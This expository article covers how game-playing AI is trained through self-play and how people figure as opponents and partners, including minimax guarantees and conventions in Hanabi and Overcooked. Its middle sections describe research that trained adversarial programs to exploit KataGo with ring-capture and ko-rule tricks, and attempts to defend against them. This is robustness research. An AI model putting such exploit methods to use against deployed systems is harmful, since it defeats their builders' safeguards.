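# Human partners and opponents in the training of competitive AI

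## How game-playing systems are trained on results alone

Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned their game through *self-play*, in which the other players are copies of the program. Their developers supply the rules and an *outcome-only objective*, a reward that depends only on how each game ends, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program then learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to make the actions that led to reward more likely. No person plays in these training games, which may start to matter when people play against the finished program, team up with it or study its games.

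The approach became famous through Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no computer can check every line of play. To deal with this, the company DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo on 30 million positions from expert human games, using supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). AlphaGo then improved through self-play, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one.

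AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. It started from random play, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). Silver and Hassabis attribute the gain to the program being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The score alone doesn't show that this was the cause, because DeepMind had also merged two neural networks into one and changed how the program evaluates positions. But it does show that a program can play well beyond Lee's level without learning from human games.

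### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position *s* and outputs a *policy*, **p**, which assigns a probability to each possible move, and a *value estimate*, *v*, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the final result for the player whose turn it is. If there are no draws, a value of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning.

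The search looks ahead from the current position by building a tree of possible continuations. It cannot follow them all, so it needs a rule for where to look next. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source program that closely follows AlphaGo Zero's design. At each position the search follows the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

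Here V is the average value estimate of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability that the policy gives the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and the total runs over all moves from that position. Suppose two moves each have P = 0.5 and share 100 visits. Move A has 79 visits and V = 0.20, which gives it a score of 0.27. Move B has 21 visits and a lower V of 0.10, but its score is 0.35, so the search tries B next. The bonus for neglected moves shrinks as visits accumulate, and most visits end up on moves whose value estimates stay high as the search explores them further.

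Training repeats the following steps. The settings are those that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, lists for AlphaGo Zero.

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move it runs 1,600 simulations of the kind just described. The share of visits that each move received forms a new probability distribution, **π**, and the program draws its move from **π**.
2. At the end of a game the rules determine the winner. Every position from that game gets a label *z*: +1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if that player went on to lose.
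3. An optimiser adjusts the network so that its policy **p** comes closer to **π** and its value estimate *v* comes closer to *z*.
4. The new network plays test games against the best one so far. If it wins 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

The loop improves play because **π** is usually better than **p**. The network produces **p** without looking ahead, while **π** comes from a search that starts with **p** and runs 1,600 simulations. Training the network to reproduce **π** gives **p** some of the benefit of that search, and the next search starts from the improved **p**.

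AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, keeps nearly all of the original training process. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, added *z* = 0 for draws and replaced the 55% test with continual updates to a single network. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaZero played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

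### What each term of the loss does

The optimiser in step 3 works by reducing a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The value term, (z − v)², penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position *v* = 0.2 and the player to move won (*z* = 1), the penalty is 0.64. If it had given *v* = 0.9, the penalty would have been 0.01. Similar positions can lead to wins or losses, and the network minimises its average penalty by predicting their average result.

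The policy term, −**π** · log **p**, penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. Suppose the search put 80% of its visits on one move and 20% on another. The penalty would be 0.69 if the network rated the two moves equally and 0.50, the minimum for that target, if it matched the search exactly.

The weight penalty, c‖θ‖², is a small constant c times the sum of the squares of the network's parameters θ. It discourages extreme parameter values, which tend to come from fitting noise in particular games.

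Nothing in the formula represents how people play or what they want from a game. The rules of Go determine *z*, the program's own search produces **π**, and *p* and *v* are the network's outputs and θ its parameters. People did choose the architecture and the settings.

The result of a game also carries little information. Wu points out that the value estimate is trained on "only one noisy binary result per entire game". If a program loses because it misjudged one corner of the board, the label −1 does not show which corner. KataGo therefore also trains its network to predict who will own each point of the board at the end, which makes learning faster. The data for these extra predictions still comes from self-play.

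### A current case: Ataraxos

In the nine years since AlphaGo Zero, training on results alone has spread to games that once seemed out of reach. Stratego is a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and the opponent learns a piece's identity only when it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. A player therefore never knows the exact position, so a search like AlphaGo Zero's has no definite starting point.

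Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, solved this with Ataraxos. Training on 163 million games of self-play made its policy more likely to choose moves that led to wins. A penalty kept the policy from settling too early on a few moves by pulling it towards random legal moves, without reference to human play. The researchers then trained a separate "belief network" on self-play games to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, the program samples plausible boards from these estimates, simulates play after each candidate move, and compares the average values. Training cost a few thousand dollars in total.

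Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and scored 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. *Nature* published the result, according to Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (1 October 2026). The terms favoured Niemeijer, who played the series over three weeks, earned extra money for each win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and return to it. The score is therefore strong evidence, at least in this game and over 20 games, that a program trained only against itself can hold up against a determined human.

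Ataraxos did this without any representation of Niemeijer. When its search plays a move forward, it uses its own policy for both sides, so it computes values for a game between two copies of Ataraxos, whoever the opponent is. Sokota and colleagues made one small allowance for people. While training the belief network, they switched off random parts of it, a standard technique called dropout, so that its guesses would generalise better to positions that arise against opponents with very different habits, such as humans.

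Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar result for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game. They trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, using only a win/loss reward. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Half a point or twenty

An objective that records only who won treats all wins as equal. Suppose a Go program is ahead late in the game and has two candidate moves. Move A wins 99% of the time, by half a point, and move B wins 98% of the time, by twenty points. (Margins can include half a point because White, who moves second, receives a bonus called *komi*, typically 7.5 points.) If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, A has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and B has 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The program plays A, however large B's winning margin is.

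Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, observe that programs of the AlphaGo family choose inferior moves once they are ahead and often win by a small margin. This doesn't hurt the programs, since a narrow win earns the same +1 as a wide one. But a student who replays the game cannot tell whether a move that gave up ten points was deep or merely good enough. The programs also play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage and the chance of winning is a poor guide to good moves. This weakness can make them lose.

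Rewarding the margin directly makes programs weaker, though it looks like the natural fix. A gamble that wins by 100 points one time in ten and otherwise loses by 5 averages +5.5 points, while a safe move that always wins by half a point averages +0.5. A program that maximises points takes the gamble and loses nine games in ten. Morandin and colleagues give this kind of trade as the reason a points reward would lead to weaker play. Their program, SAI, still maximises its chance of winning, but when it is ahead it computes that chance as though the opponent had extra points, so a comfortable lead no longer counts as a near-certain win. They tested the idea on a small 7-by-7 board.

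KataGo's reward depends on both the result and the margin. Wu adds a bonus of 0.4 × f((x − x₀)/19) to the usual +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network currently expects, 19 is the width of the board, and f is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1. The curve flattens at both ends, so an enormous win adds little more than a large one. In the example above, suppose the network expects to win by ten points and any loss would be by half a point. Move A then has a value of about 0.86 and move B about 1.08, so the program plays B. Wu said the bonus was meant to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. The reward therefore changed because of what people wanted to do with the program, although no person took part in its training.

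### Other players, and where people can come in

Go and Stratego are *zero-sum games*, in which the two sides' rewards always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a *common-payoff game*, such as the card game Hanabi, all players receive the same reward. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and build up one joint score. Most dealings between people are *mixed-motive games*, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both gain from a deal but disagree about the price.

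Self-play on results alone can be used in any of these games. Sokota and colleagues also applied the techniques behind Ataraxos to Hanabi and to *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The games differ in how much it matters that the system trained with or against a copy of itself. In two-player zero-sum games it can matter very little, because some strategies guarantee a minimum result against any opponent.

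A program may need to play differently against a person than against a copy of itself. A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against one particular way of playing. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every round. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. Against an opponent who mixes all three evenly, no strategy gains anything on average. Training only against opponents who mix evenly therefore does not teach a program to exploit players who favour rock.

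Finding a best response to people requires predicting how they play. A *human model* is a program that predicts what a person would do, and developers use it in place of people in training or testing. The most direct way to build one is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning on records of human actions. Its loss has the same form as AlphaGo Zero's policy term, with the move a person made in place of the search distribution **π**. AlphaGo's first stage in 2016 was behaviour cloning, although DeepMind wanted a strong starting point rather than a faithful model of human players. Developers have since come to rely on the method less for making systems strong. For example, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the parts of earlier approaches that Straka and Schmid could drop.

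There are three places where people can enter training of this kind: the data, the other players and the reward.

Human records can supply training data, as expert games did for AlphaGo. A developer can also shape the data to benefit people without using human records. Wu had KataGo play 5% of its practice games with a handicap and branch into odd or poor moves in others, so that it could handle the positions amateurs ask it to analyze.

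People can also replace the copies of itself that a system plays with or against in self-play, either by playing in person or through models of human players. This changes which positions come up in training and which moves win, even if the reward stays at +1 and −1.

Changing the reward changes what *z* measures. The change can be small, like KataGo's bonus for points, or much larger, making the result depend on whether the person at the board understood the game, enjoyed it or got what they wanted from it. A program cannot determine any of these from the final position.

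## When a system can safely ignore who it is playing

The case for training without people applies to two-player zero-sum games and has three steps:

1. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent.
2. Self-play brings a program close to an equilibrium strategy.
3. The program therefore needs no model of its human opponent, whose mistakes can only help it.

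An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The guarantee in step 1 is a theorem. Step 2 failed badly when researchers tested it on KataGo, and step 3 holds only for a program that aims to avoid losing.

### The guarantee

John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem* in 1928. Let A be a table of payoffs to player one, with a row for each of player one's options and a column for each of player two's. Player one picks rows with probabilities x, and player two picks columns with probabilities y. Player one's average payoff is then xᵀAy, and player two's is the negative of that. The theorem states that

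max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v

On the left, player one commits to a strategy first and player two gives the most damaging reply. On the right, player two commits first and player one gives the best reply. The theorem shows that both orders lead to the same number, v, called the *value* of the game, so going first is not a handicap. If player one uses the x that solves the left side, player one averages at least v against anyone. No strategy guarantees more, because player two can always keep player one's average from exceeding v.

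Take a penalty kick, with made-up chances of scoring:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 50% | 90% |
| Kick right | 80% | 60% |

If the kicker always kicks left, a keeper who notices will dive left and cut the scoring rate to 50%. Suppose the kicker instead chooses at random, kicking left one time in three and right otherwise. The scoring rate is ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 80% = 70% if the keeper dives left, and ⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 60% = 70% if the keeper dives right. The kicker scores 70% of the time without knowing anything about the keeper.

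In Go and chess the players take turns and see the whole board, so an equilibrium strategy needs no randomness, and in principle one can find it by working backwards from the end of the game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game tree. An agent goes left or right, and then a person does the same. If the agent goes right, the person's choice gives the agent either 3 points or 7. The agent's gain is the person's loss, so a person who plays well will choose 3, and the agent values the right branch at 3. It expects less on the left, so it goes right. The person then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7 instead of 3.

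The same reasoning works in a game tree of any size. Wherever the person has a choice, the agent has already assumed the option that is worst for itself, so any other option gives it at least as much. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why programs trained without people have done well against human experts, even though people lead them into positions unlike those in training. The reasoning holds only if the agent values those unfamiliar positions correctly.

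### Does self-play reach an equilibrium?

In *fictitious play*, one idealised form of self-play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of everything the other has done so far. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages converge to an equilibrium. The averaging is essential, because a rock-paper-scissors program that trained only against its latest version would cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever.

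Programs like KataGo don't compute exact best responses or average over their whole history, and they learn only from positions that come up in their own games. There was still some reason for optimism about Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work arguing that rock-paper-scissors cycles matter less in real games as players get stronger.

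AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against the version that beat Lee Sedol also seemed encouraging, though it tested only one opponent. If its true chance of winning each game had been below 97%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 100. An equilibrium strategy, however, has to achieve at least the value of the game against every opponent. A program's *exploitability* is how far its expected result falls below that value against a best response. Go is too large to compute this exactly, but researchers can train another program to attack the first, and the attacker's results give a lower bound on exploitability.

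### A weakness in KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained such attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. An attacker started from random play and learned only from its own moves. When its search looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, instead of its own as in ordinary self-play. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

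Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by leading it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it exposed a deeper problem.

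A player in Go captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring and wins.

More search by KataGo made the attack less reliable but did not stop it. The attacker used 600 visits per move. When KataGo used 4,096, a level at which it is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

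These results show that KataGo was far from an equilibrium strategy. When the komi rules out draws, one colour can always win with perfect play, so an equilibrium player that took each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent.

The attacker is also bad at Go, so there is a cycle after all: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs far below professional level beat the attacker.

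People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and still won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Others have used the method against several more programs, including SAI.

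David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group survives if it has two secure internal spaces, called eyes. Players can usually tell whether an eye is secure from the stones at its corners, but this rule of thumb fails for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network misjudges them by applying patterns from ordinary groups. Wu says people usually understand the exception soon after someone explains it.

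### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo had only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this work by training attackers against later KataGo networks. The table shows how often attackers won after training against each version. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research institute FAR.AI.

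| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, with ring positions in training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, after more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, after more of this training | 65,536 | 27% |
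| May 2024, with examples of newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |

The table shows that adding examples of known attacks failed to protect KataGo from new ones. The attackers differed in how they trained and for how long, so the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. Each figure is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

One new attack against the December 2023 network exploited Go's ban on moves that recreate an earlier board position, instead of using rings. KataGo gave up two stones where this rule prevented it from capturing one back, which let the attacker rescue a group that had been effectively captured. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. Extra search weakened it more than it weakened the ring attacks.

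Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the last round's attacker, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended network, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder. All of these attackers used rings, with variations that matter little to a human defender.

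The other defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain the problem with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached professional strength through self-play, but a ring attacker still won 78% of games against it when the program searched 65,536 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program is unlikely to explore such positions against an opponent with the same blind spot. They did not test this by training a comparable program in another way.

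There is some evidence that adding human games is not enough to fix the weakness to rings. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original ring attacker, starting from positions where a ring had already begun to form. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, while the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24%. Human games alone had not taught the first network to handle rings, probably because people rarely build them either. The second network's improvement is promising, but the researchers did not train a new attacker against it, and new attackers defeated the earlier defences.

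KataGo has kept improving. Its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the project has since released its own transformer design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the commercial Go-analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but gives no results against ring attacks. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it previously misjudged, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved" because rings, eyes and surrounding groups can combine in too many ways to cover with examples.

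### Avoiding losses and maximising wins

Even a program that did play an equilibrium strategy could benefit from modeling its opponent. If the penalty kicker from the earlier example faces a keeper who always dives left, the equilibrium mix still scores 70%. A kicker who knew about the habit would always kick right and score 80%.

A similar thing can happen in Carroll and colleagues' tree. Suppose the left branch led to 1 point or 10, and the person chose at random on either side. Going right would average (3 + 7) / 2 = 5 points, and going left would average (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. The agent still goes right, because it assumes that the person will choose the lower score. An opponent's mistake can never push an equilibrium player below its guarantee, but profiting fully from mistakes requires predicting them, which has its own risks.

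In an even game of Go this usually matters little, since KataGo beats nearly everyone who doesn't know the ring attack. It matters more when the program starts from a losing position, as it did in July 2026 against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin had a two-stone handicap, which gave him an initial lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He lost the first game and won the next two, the last in 221 moves, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

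If Shin played perfectly from such a lead, every move available to KataGo would lose, so the minimax guarantee is −1 for all of them and can't be used to choose between them. KataGo could win only if Shin made mistakes. Its value estimates still rank the moves, but they come from self-play, so they reflect the mistakes a copy of KataGo would make. A move that is hard for KataGo to answer may be easy for Shin, and vice versa.

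Shin, by contrast, planned for his opponent. In the second game he chose an opening that settled large areas of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, as described in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The conditions also favoured him because he had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. Three games under these terms cannot show whether a model of Shin's play would have changed the result.

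### Which games meet the conditions

The argument for leaving people out of training holds only if the game has exactly two sides with strictly opposed rewards, the program is close to equilibrium, and the user is satisfied with the guaranteed result. Go, chess, shogi, Stratego and two-player poker meet the first condition. Researchers can determine exactly whether a program is close enough to equilibrium, but only in small games.

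In larger games, matches against people are a weak test of whether a system can be exploited. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their attackers found them. Ataraxos's win over Pim Niemeijer at Stratego therefore does not rule out similar weaknesses. A trained attacker would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues also point to two other training methods that may help. The first is counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly shifts play towards the actions that would have done better in past games and has produced programs that beat poker professionals. The second trains a system against a varied population of opponents.

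With more than two players the guarantee is much weaker, because the others may act together against the program, as they can in the seven-player negotiation game Diplomacy. In a common-payoff game the other player's mistakes reduce the program's own reward. The players may also have to settle on the same equilibrium. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who has learned one rule perfectly will still crash into someone who has learned the other. Players don't need to coordinate this way in a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium strategy gives the same guarantee whichever one the opponent uses.

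## Conventions and why self-trained agents make poor partners

The two drivers on the narrow road need a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if all players use the same one. Two copies of one program have no trouble coordinating because they learned the same rule, but a person paired with the program may have trouble if they follow a different rule.

Conventions can become very strange in Hanabi. The cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and players try to lay out each colour in order, for at most 25 points. Players cannot see their own cards, so they use some turns to give each other hints. A hint points out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand, but hints are scarce. Carroll and colleagues describe agents from an earlier project that gave hints a second meaning. Among these agents, "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's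 newest card was playable, though "blue" or "green" would have worked equally well. A person who hears "red" learns which of their cards are red, but has no reason to play their newest card.

### Telling convention from skill

A team can do badly because its members play badly or because they use different conventions. To tell these apart, researchers train the same kind of agent several times, each time with a different *seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training. The *self-play score* is an agent's average score when paired with a copy of itself, and the *cross-play score* is the average score when agents from different training runs are paired. If the self-play score is high and the cross-play score is low, the agents are skilled but incompatible.

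*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and earn the most when each stands on a different one of four goals. There are 4! = 24 ways to divide up the goals. Ordinary self-play agents scored only 77 with agents from other runs. They did not lack skill, since agents from every run scored 990 with copies of themselves.

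Cross-play scores can also be low because a new partner leads an agent into situations that never arose when it trained with copies of itself, much as the ring attack did to KataGo.

*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, without any practice games together. People face this situation when they first play with a finished agent.

### Expecting 8 and getting 1

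Mistakes also matter more when they come from a partner. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second game tree. As before, the agent chooses left or right and then the person does, but now both receive the same reward. The left branch leads to either 8 points or 1. An agent that assumes a perfect partner expects 8, so it goes left. The person then makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree. Because the agent planned for the best case, a surprise can only lower its reward, whereas in the competitive tree it had planned for the worst case and could only gain from one.

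Knowing how often the person makes mistakes could change the agent's choice. Suppose the left branch leads to 8 or 1, the right branch leads to 7 or 3, and the person picks the worse option with probability e. Going left then averages 8 − 7e points and going right averages 7 − 4e, so left is better only if e is below one third. If the person errs half the time, left averages 4.5 points and right averages 5. An agent trained with skilled copies of itself acts as though e were zero, and more self-play won't correct this.

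### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, or layouts:

- **Cramped Room** is so small that the cooks easily get in each other's way.
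- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook a better position for a different part of the job.
- **Coordination Ring** is a loop in which cooks who go in opposite directions collide.
- **Forced Coordination** separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- **Counter Circuit** rewards passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing online and kept about 16 games per layout. They split the games in half and used behaviour cloning to build a human model from each half. One model served as a training partner, and the other, the *proxy human*, stood in for a real person during testing.

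They then compared three main kinds of agent. The first learned through self-play. The second came from a population of three agents that trained with each other, with altered copies of the best replacing the worst. The third, the human-aware agent, learned by playing with the cloned human model. In most layouts it began with self-play and gradually switched to the model, because agents that started with a competent model tended to let it do all the work.

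The self-play and population agents did very well with agents like themselves. With the proxy human, they struggled to match even the cloned model, which only imitates people. The human-aware agent did much better. The proxy's mistakes cannot fully explain the other agents' low scores, because an agent trained directly with the proxy scored far higher with it.

Next, 60 people each played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it scored statistically significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

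The gain was weaker with real people than with the proxy, and the evidence for it is somewhat fragile. The researchers excluded 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the person was mostly getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. When they included these games in the analysis, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gain shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept using one route to deliver soup even when a person was standing in it. People noticed and moved aside, but the proxy could not learn to do so. The cloned model also represented human play poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

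The self-play agents' failures often looked like mismatched conventions. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, so they waited there while their human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with their partner until the person gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

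A human model can also make coordination worse. The researchers built a planning program that computed its best actions from a model of its partner. The program did well with the proxy when it had the proxy's exact model, but when it relied on the other cloned model, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

The human-aware agent may have succeeded because its training was more varied, rather than because of anything specific to people. A cloned model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population training had not helped, but they did not rule it out. If it is right, developers may not need human data.

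### Removing arbitrary signals

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced *Other-Play* in 2020 to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices. Suppose two players who can't communicate each pick one of five doors and score only if they pick the same one. Four doors are plain and worth 10 points each, and the fifth is painted and worth 9. Self-play agents settle on one of the plain doors and score 10 with their copies. Agents from two different runs pick the same plain door only a quarter of the time, so they average 2.5.

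Other-Play changes the training game by randomly relabelling whatever is interchangeable for one of the players. The agent then maximises

average over φ of S(π, φ(π))

where π is the agent's policy and φ(π) is the same policy after a random relabelling. If the agent always picks plain door 1, its relabelled copy may pick any plain door, so the pair averages 2.5. If it picks the painted door, the pair scores 9. Separately trained agents therefore all choose the painted door. In Hanabi, Other-Play relabels the colours, so a private meaning for "red" no longer pays.

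Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that Other-Play requires developers to know in advance which things are interchangeable. This is easy to work out for card colours but harder for kitchens. If one pot is closer to the onions than the other, relabelling cannot swap them, but the cooks may still need a convention about which to fill first. The paper reports that across six layouts of Overcooked V2, a newer version of the game with limited visibility, Other-Play agents scored 121 to 175 with copies of themselves but only −11 to 62 with agents from other runs.

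*Off-belief learning*, introduced in 2021, changes what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. It works in levels:

1. The developers choose a reference policy, such as picking legal moves at random.
2. The agent estimates the hidden cards as though every past move had come from that reference policy.
3. It simulates play from hands that fit this estimate and learns which actions score well.
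4. The resulting policy becomes the reference policy for the next level.

Suppose a partner hints "red". At the first level, the agent assumes that the partner plays at random, so it learns only which cards are red. At the second level, it assumes that the partner is a first-level player, who gives hints because their literal content is useful. A hint about a red card now suggests that the card may be worth playing. Separate training runs start from the same random player, so they tend to produce the same interpretations.

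This worked well between agents trained by the same method. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports Hanabi scores for a range of agents. Level-four off-belief agents averaged 24.2 points with copies of themselves and 23.9 with agents from other training runs. The corresponding averages for Other-Play agents were 23.9 and 23.0. But with agents developed by unrelated methods, the averages dropped to 13.5 for off-belief learning and 16.4 for Other-Play. Agents that avoid inventing private codes can still fail to understand a partner that uses one.

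### Practising with varied partners

*Fictitious Co-Play* trains an agent to handle many conventions rather than avoid them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 agents separately through self-play and saved each at three points: before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then froze these 96 versions and trained a new agent to play well with all of them.

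Partners from different training runs have different conventions, and the saved versions vary in skill. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The half-trained and untrained partners were essential. Paired with a proxy human, the full method averaged 10.6 soup deliveries per game, while a version trained only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7. Paired with partners that acted almost at random, the two versions averaged 8.6 and 1.0, respectively. Adding training partners with different network designs did not improve the full method.

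In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than self-play, population training and an agent trained with a cloned human model. Participants also preferred it to all three. This supports the idea that variety among training partners matters more than human data, but a stronger test would have used more human data. Strouse and colleagues collected only five human games per layout and trained the cloned model on half of that data. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many games.

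Many agents in a population can also share the same gap. *PopGen* (2026) describes tests with scripted partners that served soup but never fetched an onion. With these partners, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot, so the team could not make soup. Fictitious Co-Play agents also kept to plating, and did little when the partner was already doing it. An agent trained with the paper's method added about five onions per game.

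### Practising in varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training an agent on many layouts might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with *cross-environment training*. A program generates many kitchens by moving the onions, pots and serving points, and one agent practises in them. A rule such as "always use the top pot" becomes unreliable, because the useful pot may be anywhere. The method improved coordination with new human partners, even though the agent had trained only through self-play.

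Some conventions persist even when agents train in different environments. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents on a task in which two players must meet at either of two goals. Agents trained across different environments coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners, because moving the goals does not settle which one to meet at.

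Zhang and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of variety in Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained six partners across many generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and then trained a new agent with these partners in varied kitchens. They also had the agent predict what the game would look like one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's action.

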